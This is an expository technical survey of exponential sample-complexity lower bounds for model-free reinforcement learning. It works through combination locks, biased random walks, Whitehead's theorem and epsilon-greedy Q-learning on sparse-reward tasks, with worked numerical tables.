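# Exponential sample-complexity lower bounds for model-free reinforcement learning with sparse rewards

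## Episodes, value functions and what a lower bound says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. On some tasks of H steps, two of the most common methods, policy gradients and Q-learning with random exploration, need about 2^H attempts to find a good way to act, while other algorithms need a number that grows only as a small power of H.

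### A corridor with a prize at the end

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of eleven cells. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left from cell 1 leaves it in place. After ten moves it returns to cell 1 and starts again. Stepping into cell 11 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Cell 11 is ten moves away, so the agent gets the reward only if every move is to the right.

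The cells are the *states*, and left and right are the *actions*. One run of ten moves is an *episode*, and the number of actions in an episode is the *horizon*, H. The corridor is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) because the next cell and the reward depend only on the current cell and the action. Transitions in an MDP can also be random, with P(s′ | s, a) denoting the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The corridor's reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero except at a few states or at the end of a few action sequences. The problem is *tabular* because S = 11 states and A = 2 actions are few enough for a computer to store a separate number for each state-action pair.

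A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every step. The *value function* of a policy π, written Vₕ(s), is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode for an agent that is in state s and follows π. The *Q-function*, Qₕ(s, a), is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Suppose a coin-tossing agent is in cell 8 with three moves left. It needs three rights in a row to reach the prize, so its value is 1/8. The Q-function is 1/4 for "right", because the agent then needs two more rights, and 0 for "left". With only two moves left, the agent can't reach the prize and all of these numbers are 0, which is why both functions carry the index h.

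Anyone who knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can find the best policy without a single trial. The optimal Q-function, Q\*, obeys the Bellman equation

Q\*ₕ(s, a) = expected value of [ r + maxₐ′ Q\*ₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Starting from the last step, where nothing follows, one fills in the values backwards. The policy that always takes the action with the largest Q\* is then optimal from every state at once, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, explain. For a tabular problem this is easy work. The trouble starts when the agent does not know the probabilities and rewards and has to discover them by acting.

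Some of the theorems concern tasks with no fixed end. In these tasks, a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). This number, the *discounted horizon*, takes the place of H. For γ = 0.99, it is 100.

### Learning values and learning policies

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of estimates of Q\*. Each time the agent takes action a in state s at step h, receives r and arrives in s′, it changes one entry:

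Qₕ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qₕ(s, a) + α [ r + maxₐ′ Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate in the brackets. That estimate is the reward just received plus the largest entry for the next state. (In discounted problems, γ multiplies the maximum and the step index drops out.) If every entry in the corridor example starts at 0 and α = 1/2, the first episode that reaches the prize changes only the entry for "right" in cell 10, from 0 to 1/2. If the next episode also succeeds, "right" in cell 9 rises to 1/4 and "right" in cell 10 to 3/4. Information about the prize therefore moves back through the table one cell at a time.

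The update rule does not specify which actions the agent tries. A common choice is *ε-greedy*, in which the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest current value estimate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q\* with probability 1, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, which is the difficulty in the corridor.

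A policy-gradient method works on the policy itself. It writes the policy as a function of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and climbs the expected total reward J(θ):

θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ).

Here the gradient ∇J(θ) points in the direction in which J rises fastest, and η is the step size. In a tabular problem, θ can hold one number for each state and action, and the *softmax* formula converts these to probabilities by making π(a | s) proportional to exp θ(s, a). If the corridor agent had one parameter, the probability p of stepping right, its expected reward would be p^10, and gradient ascent would push p towards 1.

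Without knowledge of the MDP the agent cannot compute the gradient, but it can estimate it, because

∇J(θ) = expected value of Σₕ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ) · Qₕ(sₕ, aₕ),

where the expectation runs over episodes that the current policy produces. REINFORCE, which *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes as one of the original policy-gradient methods, plays complete episodes and puts the reward that the agent actually went on to collect in the place of Q. Actions that preceded a large reward then become more probable.

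Both methods are *model-free*. The model here means the transition probabilities and the rewards. A model-based algorithm estimates them, typically by counting how often each action led from one state to another, and plans with the estimate. A model-free algorithm updates values or a policy directly, without that estimate. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in this sense. Skipping the estimate saves memory. Among the algorithms the paper compares, the model-based ones store on the order of S²AH numbers and the model-free ones on the order of SAH, which for the corridor means 2,420 against 220. This definition of "model-free" doesn't restrict how an algorithm explores, and theorems that cover all model-free algorithms need a stricter one.

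### Counting episodes

The *sample complexity* of an algorithm is the number of episodes it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. For tabular problems, a polynomial number suffices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes a model-based algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), that succeeds on every tabular MDP with about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

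The corridor illustrates the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. An agent that picks actions by coin toss reaches the prize in one episode out of 2^H on average. The table compares the average number of episodes it needs to reach its first prize with the MVP formula, for corridors of H + 1 cells and ε = 1/2.

| Horizon H | Coin tossing, 2^H | MVP formula, SAH³/ε² |
|---|---|---|
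| 10 | 1,024 | 88,000 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 6.7 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 51 million |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 808 million |

Coin tossing looks better on the short corridor, but each extra cell doubles the average number of episodes it needs to reach the reward, while doubling the corridor's whole length multiplies the polynomial by only about sixteen. Somewhere past twenty steps, coin tossing becomes the slower of the two. At a hundred steps, a computer playing a billion episodes a second would take about 40 trillion years to play as many episodes as coin tossing needs on average.

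Many theorems are stated in terms of *regret* instead of episodes. Regret is the total reward the agent has given up so far by not following the best policy. Each measure can be converted into the other. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average regret per episode shrinks, and a policy drawn at random from those the agent has used is probably good. Jin and colleagues work out this conversion with a success probability of at least 2/3. In terms of regret, an algorithm with exponential sample complexity loses nearly the full reward in every episode for exponentially many episodes.

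### One algorithm or every algorithm

To prove an upper bound on sample complexity, one gives an algorithm and shows that it succeeds within a given number of episodes on every problem of a given size. A lower bound establishes that fewer than a given number of episodes is not enough, and what its proof requires depends on which algorithms the bound is meant to cover.

An *algorithm-specific lower bound* applies to one algorithm or one class of algorithms, and a single hard problem is enough to prove it. The corridor is such a problem for the agent that chooses actions by coin toss until it first sees a reward, and the proof is the calculation of 1/2^H.

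An *information-theoretic lower bound* applies to every possible algorithm, so it can't be proved using a single problem. In the corridor, for example, an algorithm that ignores its experience and always steps right needs no episodes to solve the problem. The proof therefore needs a family of problems that look the same until the agent finds what distinguishes them. Suppose there are A buttons, exactly one of which gives a reward, and consider the A problems that differ only in which button that is. Until it presses the right button, a deterministic algorithm receives only zeros, so it presses the same buttons in the same order in every problem. After k presses, it has found the rewarding button in at most k of the A problems. It therefore needs at least A/2 presses to succeed on half the family, and an algorithm that randomises its order does no better on average.

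If we replace the buttons with 2^H separate action sequences that share no states, the same argument gives an exponential lower bound for every algorithm, but the number of states S also grows exponentially. When S is polynomial in H, no such bound can hold for every algorithm, because MVP solves every problem of that kind with polynomially many episodes. An exponential lower bound for a tabular problem of modest size therefore applies only to particular algorithms. Foster and Rakhlin give the standard example, a chain known as a combination lock, on which ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of 2^H episodes and better exploration needs only polynomially many.

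The gap between the two kinds of bound can also be small. Chi and colleagues describe one such case for discounted problems with a *simulator*, which lets the learner draw a next state from any state and action it chooses, so exploration is not an obstacle. No algorithm can guarantee accuracy ε on all such problems with fewer than about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) draws. Plain Q-learning needs about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) iterations on one problem with just four states and two actions. The extra factor is the discounted horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, but both counts are polynomial. A modified Q-learning that reduces the variance of its updates removes this factor, so the gap is due to the plain update rule rather than the task.

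### Samples and gradient steps

"Exponentially slow" can also refer to different quantities, such as iterations or samples. Converting between them is simple for Q-learning in the simulator setting, where each iteration draws one sample for each of the SA pairs, but not for policy gradients. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) assumed that the method receives the exact gradient at every step, as if it could play unlimited episodes between updates. They proved that the number of updates can still be exponential in the discounted horizon, or larger. Because their method draws no samples, the theorem doesn't establish how much experience an agent needs. The result also doesn't automatically apply to a method that estimates its gradients, since noise sends the parameters along a different path.

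Conversely, a few large, exact gradient steps might be enough in the corridor, but an agent that has never seen the prize has nothing from which to estimate even one of them. A theorem about samples covers this case, unlike one about exact gradients.

### The worst case and the typical case

All of these bounds concern the worst case. Foster and Rakhlin write the underlying question as the minimax problem of finding the algorithm with the best worst-case performance. This explains why the polynomial guarantee looks worse than coin tossing in the first row of the table. The 88,000 episodes have to be enough for every MDP with eleven states, two actions and ten steps, including ones with noisy transitions, and the corridor is far from the hardest of them.

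An exponential lower bound doesn't imply that any given task is hard, because researchers construct the hard problems on purpose, and a small change can make them easy. If the reward is in cell 4 of the corridor, an agent that chooses its moves by coin toss finds it with probability at least 1/8 in each episode, however long the corridor is. Whether the tasks people care about resemble this short walk or the long corridor is an empirical question that can't be answered by theorems of this type. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph is largely about better ways to explore, but they write that it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains.

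## Why random actions almost never reach a rare reward

### The combination lock

The corridor is easier than it needs to be because the right action is the same in every cell. In the *combination lock*, Foster and Rakhlin's standard example, the right action can differ from step to step. A lock has H steps and A actions, and exactly one action, a\*ₕ, is correct at each step h. The agent does not know the sequence of correct actions, called the *code*. The agent starts in state 1. In state h, the correct action leads to state h + 1, and any other action leads to a failed state, where the agent stays until the episode ends. The correct action in state H earns a reward of 1, and every other reward is 0. There are only H + 1 states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.

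An agent that picks actions uniformly at random is correct with probability 1/A at each step, so it opens the lock with probability A^−H per episode. Since the episodes are independent, it needs A^H episodes on average to succeed once. With two actions this is 2^H, the same as for coin tossing in the corridor, which is about 1.05 million episodes at H = 20 and 1.1 × 10^15 at H = 50. The lock in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has ten actions and 100 steps, so a random agent opens it with probability 10^−100 per episode.

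The base of the exponential is the number of actions at each step divided by the number that keep the reward reachable. In a lock from *Curious Explorer* (2021), two of the four actions at each step are safe, so the base is two and each extra step halves the chance of success.

A random agent's furthest progress also grows very slowly with more episodes. With two actions, half of all episodes fail at the first step and a quarter at the second. The longest run of correct actions in N episodes is around log₂ N, so the best of a million episodes on the 50-step lock typically reaches about step 20, and doubling the number of episodes adds about one more step.

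This arithmetic also applies to ε-greedy at the start of learning. If all value estimates begin at 0, they stay equal until the first reward, so an agent with two actions takes each with probability 1/2. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this argument to derive a lower bound of 2^H expected samples.

### Guessing the whole code at once

The bound holds even if the learner does not choose its actions uniformly at random. Suppose the code is equally likely to be any of the A^H sequences, and the learner's actions before its first reward do not depend on the code. Then the probability that the learner gets a reward within N episodes is at most N · A^−H.

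The button argument from the previous section applies here with A^H buttons. As long as the learner receives no reward, its coin tosses determine in advance which N sequences it will try. These include at most N of the A^H equally likely codes.

A learner of this kind therefore needs at least A^H/2 episodes for an even chance of success. Its best strategy is to try the codes without repeating any, which takes (A^H + 1)/2 episodes on average, about half as many as uniform guessing.

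This argument applied to every algorithm in the button problem, because an agent that pressed a wrong button learned only that it was wrong. The same is true of a tree with one rewarding leaf, which the section on large state spaces discusses. An agent learns more from a failed episode in the lock. If it fails at step 7, it has seen itself pass through states 1 to 7, so it has learned six correct actions and one wrong one.

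A learner that records the result of each action can open the lock quickly. It repeats the actions that have worked, then tries a new one in the furthest state it has reached. Each failure rules out one action in one state, so the learner fails at most H(A − 1) times before the lock opens. With two actions and 50 steps, it needs at most 51 episodes, compared with about 1.1 × 10^15 for random actions. With ten actions and 100 steps, it needs at most 901, compared with 10^100.

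Random exploration discards this evidence. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) point out in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* that the usual methods store only a single estimated value for each action. From that number alone, an agent can't tell an action it has never tried from one it has tried many times and found to be poor.

An agent may need to observe the state even after its first success. The 100-step, ten-action lock in *Kinematic State Abstraction* has two good states at every step, each with its own correct action, and which one the agent enters next is random. Any fixed sequence of actions succeeds with probability at most 2^−τ, where τ is the number of steps at which the two correct actions differ. If the correct actions are chosen at random, they differ at about 90 of the 100 steps. A sequence that opened the lock once will therefore almost never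 open it again, so the agent has to learn the correct action for each state.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version of the bound. In their setting, someone chooses a policy without knowing the MDP, collects episodes with it, and hands the data to a learning algorithm, which may process them in any way it likes. To find a policy within ε of the best with failure probability δ, the algorithm needs on the order of

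A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes in the worst case. The exponent is the number of steps or the number of states less one, whichever is smaller, because a chain of distinct states cannot be longer than the supply of states. The hard problem in the proof is a version of the combination lock. Xiao and colleagues also gave a nearly matching upper bound for uniformly random data, using a simple model-based algorithm. The exponential cost thus comes from how the agent gathers its data, and no better way of learning from the same data removes it.

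Xiao and colleagues also concluded that the uniform policy is the best choice for collecting data, since preferring one action makes some codes harder to find. For example, an agent that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 needs 2.5^20 episodes on average, or 91 million, to open the 20-step lock whose code uses only the less likely action. With equal probabilities, it needs 1.05 million. They further concluded that even if the data come from a policy already within 2ε of the best, improving it to within ε can take exponentially many episodes, because the missing reward may also lie behind a lock. Both conclusions assume that the data-collecting policy stays fixed. A learner that can choose its next actions based on what it has seen needs only a polynomial number of episodes.

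### Chains on which mistakes can be undone

A long task with a single reward at the end is not always hard for random exploration. In one example, the states form a chain numbered 0 to n, with the reward at n. An agent starts at 0 and at each step moves forward with probability p or back with probability q = 1 − p, except that a backward move from 0 leaves it in place. There is no time limit.

Let tₖ be the average number of steps it takes to get from state k to state k + 1 for the first time. From state 0 the agent just waits for a forward move, so t₀ = 1/p. From any later state, it always spends one step. With probability q that step is backwards, and the agent then needs tₖ₋₁ steps to return to k and tₖ more to get from there to k + 1. This gives

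tₖ = 1 + q (tₖ₋₁ + tₖ), which rearranges to tₖ = 1/p + (q/p) tₖ₋₁.

If p = 1/2, the ratio q/p is 1, and each state adds the same amount: tₖ = 2(k + 1). Summing over the whole chain gives n(n + 1) steps, or roughly n². If p is less than 1/2, each tₖ is more than q/p times the one before it, and the sum is

T(n) = q [ (q/p)^n − 1 ] / (q − p)² − n / (q − p).

The first term dominates on long chains, so the time grows in proportion to ((1 − p)/p)^n. The formula also covers p above 1/2, where this power shrinks towards zero and the time grows only linearly. For that case, *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) gives the time as n/(2p − 1) on a line without a wall behind the start.

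| Chain length n | p = 0.55 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.45 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 110 | 254 | 177,124 |
| 20 | 156 | 420 | 2,788 | 1.0 × 10^10 |
| 50 | 455 | 2,550 | 1.25 million | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 955 | 10,100 | 28.5 billion | 1.5 × 10^48 |

The corridor from the previous section, with its prize ten moves away, is the symmetric chain with n = 10. A coin-tossing agent needs 110 moves on average to reach the prize. The task was hard because the episode ended after ten moves and sent the agent back to the start. If episodes lasted 220 moves, the agent would get the prize in at least half of them, because a waiting time exceeds twice its average at most half the time.

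Other tasks in which every move can be undone behave similarly. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites a bound of order S² on the average time a uniform random walk takes to reach a given state in grid worlds.

A slight bias away from the goal makes the walk take much longer. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed Q-learning on state spaces where the number of actions leading towards the goal is the same in every state away from the boundary, and so is the number leading away. A learner whose estimates all start at zero moves at random until it first reaches the goal, and its distance from the goal follows the walk above. If 51% of its moves lead away from the goal, it takes about 63,000 steps to cross a chain of length 100, six times as many as with a fair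 coin. At 55%, it takes 28.5 billion steps.

Whitehead expected a backward bias in many interesting problems. A robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than something helpful, because the parts have to go together in a fairly strict order. This example is plausible but not a measurement, and even a small bias can matter. The bias is strong in the chain that *Curious Explorer* calls Consecutive Crossroad Traps, where one of the four actions in every state leads forward and the other three lead back. This corresponds to the last column of the table.

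The agent can also create the bias itself. Suppose a chain has two actions and an ε-greedy agent currently rates the backward one higher, perhaps because of a small reward near the start. It then moves forward only when it explores and draws the forward action, which happens with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, q/p is 19, whereas choosing actions uniformly at random would make it 1. Zhang and colleagues analyze a chain with forward probability below one half and find that ε-greedy needs exponentially many steps to try every action in every state.

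A learner that keeps track of what it has tried does not need exponentially many steps on such chains. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) considered deterministic tasks with n states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Their learner receives −1 for each action, so actions it has tried look worse than actions it hasn't. It reaches the goal in O(n³) steps, which is the best possible worst-case order for an algorithm that starts without knowledge of the task. Jin and colleagues trace the combination lock back to Koenig and Simmons.

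### Repeating the same action

One possible remedy is to improve the exploration noise without keeping any record of what the agent has tried. Under ordinary ε-greedy, every sequence of k exploratory actions is equally likely, with probability (ε/A)^k. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) changed this in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* by having the agent draw a duration along with each exploratory action and repeat the action for that many steps. The probability of a duration n is proportional to 1/n², so most repetitions are short but long ones still occur fairly often.

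This makes the reward much easier to reach in the corridor. About 0.61/H of durations are at least H steps long, and half of those repetitions go right because there are two actions. With H = 50, an agent that explores from its first move therefore goes straight to the reward in about one episode in 160, compared with one in 2^50 if it chooses every action by coin toss.

Repeating actions gives no such gain for an arbitrary code. Any form of noise assigns a probability to each of the A^H action sequences, and these probabilities add up to 1. Repetition makes sequences such as right-right-right more likely, so it must make sequences that keep switching less likely by the same total amount. Averaged over all codes, the chance of success in one episode is still A^−H. The N · A^−H bound applies without change because how long each action is repeated does not depend on the code.

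Dabney and colleagues observed both effects in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row per step, moving either straight down or diagonally to the right. It must go right every time to reach the reward in the far corner. When the same action meant "right" in every state, repeating actions clearly outperformed ordinary ε-greedy. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the meaning of the two actions separately in each state.

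Repetition also helped in less artificial tasks. When Dabney and colleagues added it to R2D2, a deep value-learning agent, the agent's average shortfall from human-level play on 57 Atari games fell from 0.102 to 0.077, on a scale where random play has a shortfall of 1. This fits the idea behind the method, that an action often has much the same effect in many states, as when pushing a joystick left usually moves the character left.

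Neural networks can exploit the same regularity without any repetition. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) describes this on a chain where one action is correct in every state. A network that generalises across states easily learns to predict that action everywhere and then suddenly solves the entire chain. An experiment on such a chain can make an exploration method look better than it is. Randomising which action is correct in each state, as in the combination lock, removes this shortcut and restores the exponential difficulty.

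### Changing one property of the lock

Three properties of the lock together make it hard for random exploration, and changing any one of them can make it manageable.

One reason random actions almost never reach a rare reward is that a mistake destroys all progress. If a wrong action instead left the agent in the same state and used up only one step, an agent that acted uniformly at random and remembered nothing would need an average of A attempts per state, where A is the number of actions. Getting through H states would then take an average of AH steps, if the episode lasted long enough. With ten actions and 100 states, that is 1,000 steps.

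Another reason is that the agent receives no reward along the way. If each correct action earned a small reward, the agent could start learning the correct sequence long before it reached the end. A learner that kept the rewarded actions and guessed only the next one would need about A episodes per step, or about AH episodes for all H steps.

The third is that the noise is not biased toward the correct sequence. An agent that chose the correct action with probability 0.9 at every step would open a 100-step lock about once in 38,000 episodes. The expected number of episodes still grows exponentially with H, but each extra step multiplies it by only 1.11, compared with 10 for uniform guessing among ten actions.

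Intermediate rewards help only if they guide the agent toward the rare reward. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests exploration on a task where the agent's first action selects one of two locks. One lock gives a reward of 0.25 and the other gives 1. The failed state also gives a small reward at every step, up to 1/8 over an episode. An agent that acts at random nearly always ends up in the failed state, so almost all of its early reward comes from there.

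## Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration

ε-greedy exploration works fairly well when each episode is a single decision. Foster and Rakhlin give its regret after T decisions as order T^(2/3), compared with √T for better methods. After a million decisions, that is a regret of 10,000 rather than 1,000, up to constants. On the combination lock, however, its regret is exponential in H. Q-learning updates its table after every step, but the updates in a failed episode don't change any of the table's numbers, so it doesn't learn the code piece by piece.

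### Whitehead's theorem

The exponential result for Q-learning comes from Whitehead's 1991 paper, which also supplied the random walk in the previous section. The theorem covers a learner whose table starts at zero and that receives a reward of 1 on entering a goal state and 0 otherwise. Actions are deterministic, and each has an inverse. No state is more than k moves from the goal, where k is the *depth* of the state space. At every distance below k, the same proportions of actions lead closer to the goal, lead further away, or leave the distance unchanged. At distance k, the actions that would lead further away leave the distance unchanged instead.

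If more actions lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected time to learn the actions along an optimal path grows at least exponentially with k. The base of the exponential is the number of actions that lead away from the goal divided by the number that lead towards it. The proof treats the search before the first reward as the random walk described earlier.

The exponent is the depth of the space, which can be much larger than the agent's starting distance from the goal. Suppose the agent starts 10 moves from the goal and 55% of its moves lead away. By the walk formula from the previous section, it needs 254 steps on average if the space is 10 deep, 2,534 if it is 20 deep and 24.7 billion if it is 100 deep. The average grows because the agent drifts into the far part of the space and has to find its way back. If its moves are equally likely to lead toward the goal or away from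 it, the average at a depth of 100 is 1,910 steps.

A two-dimensional grid of depth k has on the order of k² states, so a search time exponential in k is exponential in only the square root of the number of states. Whitehead calls this growth "moderately exponential".

### A table that stays at zero

In Whitehead's spaces, the agent can undo any mistake, so the exponential cost requires a bias away from the goal, whereas on a lock it arises even when right and wrong actions are equally likely. Jin and colleagues make the argument for episodic tasks in an appendix, using a variant of the lock in which every episode starts in the same state, s\*.

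During the first H/2 steps, one action, a\*, keeps the agent in s\*. Any other action sends it to a random other state, and it can't return. During the remaining H/2 steps, no action moves the agent. If it is still in s\*, it earns 1 each time it takes a\*; otherwise it earns 0. (The appendix indexes this reward to the last step only, but the optimum it states, H/2, requires a reward at every step of the second half.) The first half is the lock, and the second half makes the reward large, so each failed episode earns H/2 less than the optimum.

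Now consider an episode that goes wrong at step 7. Every reward in it is 0, and so is every entry in the table. Each update therefore reads

Qₕ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · 0 + α [ 0 + 0 ] = 0.

This holds for any learning rate α, and for the six correct actions as well as the wrong one. A million such episodes leave the table unchanged. Each entry holds only an estimate of future reward, and the table assigns the same value to staying in s\* as to leaving it.

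The first non-zero entry can appear only after the agent has taken a\* at each of the first H/2 steps of an episode. Jin and colleagues bound the probability of this by A^(−H/2), so the algorithm incurs regret of H/2 per episode until the number of episodes is of order A^(H/2). In their comparison of algorithms, Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration has regret of at least order min(T, A^(H/2)) when the table starts at zero, where T is the total number of steps. For H = 40 and two actions, this means regret of 20 in nearly all of about 1.05 million episodes.

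Using the data more thoroughly doesn't change this. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, considered a learner that refits its entire value function to all past episodes before each new one. Their task is a chain of N states in which the agent must move right at every step, and each move to the right fails with probability 1/N. As long as every observed reward is zero, the fitted values are zero, whatever features the learner uses to represent states. The learner takes at least 2^(N−1) − 1 episodes in expectation to reach the rewarding state for the first time.

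### Twenty steps and two actions

The bound of A^(−H/2) depends on how the agent chooses among actions with equal estimates. If it breaks ties at random, every action before the first reward has probability 1/A, regardless of ε. Many programs instead choose the first of the tied actions, so the agent defaults to the same action in every state and deviates only when exploring.

In the previous section's lock with 20 steps and two actions, an agent with ε = 0.1 picks its preferred action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, since half of the exploratory moves also pick the preferred action. *Success Probability of Exploration* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2016) describes this value of ε as the textbook default.

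| How the agent breaks ties | Success per episode | Average episodes to first success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 1.05 million |
| Fixed, correct in every state | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Fixed, correct in 10 of 20 states | 5.8 × 10^−14 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| Fixed, wrong in every state | 9.5 × 10^−27 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Averaged over all codes, a fixed preference succeeds in one episode out of 2^20, the same rate as random tie-breaking, but nearly all of that average comes from the few codes that agree with the preference. For a typical code, which matches the preference at about half the steps, the wait is sixteen million times longer than with random tie-breaking. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) builds a lower bound around the case in the last row, using value functions whose greedy policy moves toward the bad state at each early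 step.

A programmer can fix this particular problem by shuffling the ties. That brings the wait back to 1.05 million episodes and no lower.

### A small reward in the wrong place

Learning can create the same kind of preference. Suppose a wrong first action on the 20-step lock earns a reward of 0.01. Opening the lock still earns 1, so the best policy is unchanged.

With random tie-breaking, the agent takes the wrong first action within a few episodes, and that action's entry rises above zero. The entry for the correct action stays at zero because no reward has yet followed it. From then on, the agent takes the correct first action only when it explores, with probability 0.05. The chance of opening the lock in an episode falls from 2^−20 to 0.05 × 2^−19, or one in 10.5 million. An agent that ignored rewards and chose actions uniformly at random would open the lock ten times faster on average.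 Reducing ε to 0.01 makes the expected wait another ten times longer. The size of the decoy reward doesn't matter, because the greedy choice depends only on which entry is larger.

One decoy affects a single step, so the loss is a constant factor, but a small penalty on every correct action applies along the whole path. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) adds such a penalty to the N-row DeepSea grid from the previous section. Each move to the right along the diagonal has a penalty of 0.01/N, and a chest in the far corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. An agent that always does what looks best on current evidence never opens the chest, because it expects the chest to be worth zero on average and can avoid the penalties for going there.

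Osband and colleagues put the learning time at order 2^N for agents that add random noise to the greedy choice. This is right for noise that stays close to uniform, but ε-greedy Q-learning with a small fixed ε takes much longer. The first time the agent goes right from a diagonal cell, the penalty for that move pushes the Q-value for "right" below zero, while the Q-value for "left" stays at 0. After that, it goes right from that cell with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, returning to the h-th diagonal cell takes 20^(h−1) episodes on average. In a cell where the agent has never gone right, the two actions still tie, so on average it goes left once before it first goes right, and each time it goes left it has to make another return trip. For N = 20, these return trips add up to about 5.5 × 10^24 episodes over all cells, compared with 1.05 million without the penalty.

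### After the first success

The agent, breaking ties at random, first opens the plain 20-step lock after about a million episodes. This success changes only one entry in the Q-table, the one for the correct action in state 20. The entries for state 19 stay the same because the agent updated that state one step earlier, when the entries for state 20 were still zero.

To get a positive entry in state 19, the agent has to reach that state again and take the correct action there. The table gives it no help on the way, because all entries for earlier states are still tied at zero, so this takes 2^19 episodes on average. State 18 then takes 2^18, and so on back to state 1, which takes two. The total, including the first success, is

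2^20 + 2^19 + … + 2 = 2^21 − 2,

or about 2.1 million episodes. For a lock of H steps it is 2^(H+1) − 2. Carrying the reward back thus takes about as long as finding it. With more actions it adds relatively less, since the terms of the sum shrink faster. For ten actions, it makes the total only 11% larger than the first wait.

On the plain lock, the greedy policy is correct in every state once state 1 has a positive entry, because the wrong action has an entry of 0. The values may still be far too low. If α = 1/2, the first positive entry in state 1 can be around one millionth, while its true value is 1. With the decoy, the agent therefore keeps preferring the 0.01 until further visits raise the correct entry above it.

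*Recursive Backwards Q-Learning in Deterministic Environments* (2024) points out that even an agent that always follows the optimal path needs several episodes to bring the final reward back to the start. On the lock, such an agent would need 20 episodes. The learner in the calculation above needs another million because it must rediscover most of the path for each update.

An agent can avoid this part of the sample complexity by storing the episode and applying the same updates in reverse order, starting from the last step, so that each update uses a value that has just changed. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) illustrates this on a task with four states and a single recorded episode of five moves, including one step back. Five updates in reverse order, with a learning rate of 1, give the optimal policy. Eligibility traces have a similar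 effect because they keep a fading record of recent state-action pairs and credit all of them when a reward arrives.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, use reverse updates in a zero-initialised, ε-greedy Q-learning algorithm for reaching a target state. Their learning rate is 1/n at the n-th visit to a state-action pair, so the first update overwrites the old value, and one backward pass can carry the full reward to the start. On the lock, the agent has taken the correct first action about half a million times without reward before its first success, so the learning rate there has fallen to about two millionths. The backward pass after that success still makes every correct entry positive, which is enough for the greedy policy to choose the correct actions.

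In *ReversedQ*, replacing forward updates with backward ones raised the score of a more sophisticated exploration method on a chain from 22% to 44%, where 0% is random play and 100% is optimal play. On a five-step lock, the score rose from 10% to 22%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

None of these changes shortens the wait for the first success. In an episode without reward, a backward pass carries back only zeros, and a trace multiplies an error of zero. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) separates exploration from learning in a test of experience replay, in which the agent stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly. The test uses a lock with n states and two actions, and fills the memory in advance with all 2^n possible action sequences, exactly one of which reaches the reward. Because the exploration is already done, the test measures only how quickly the learner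 uses the result. For n = 16, the memory holds 131,070 transitions. A learner that draws them uniformly at random needs about 262,000 draws on average before its greedy policy is correct, while sixteen updates in the right order would be enough. Better replay saves computation here, but the 65,536 sequences must still be played to fill the memory.

### Softmax exploration, decaying ε and SARSA

Whitehead expected the exponential bound to also apply to any learner that relies on unbiased search until it first solves the task. Several common variants of the algorithm rely on such search.

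*Softmax* exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is a temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform and a low one makes it nearly greedy. If all Q-values are zero, all actions are equally likely at every temperature, so the first success on the 20-step lock again takes 1.05 million episodes on average.

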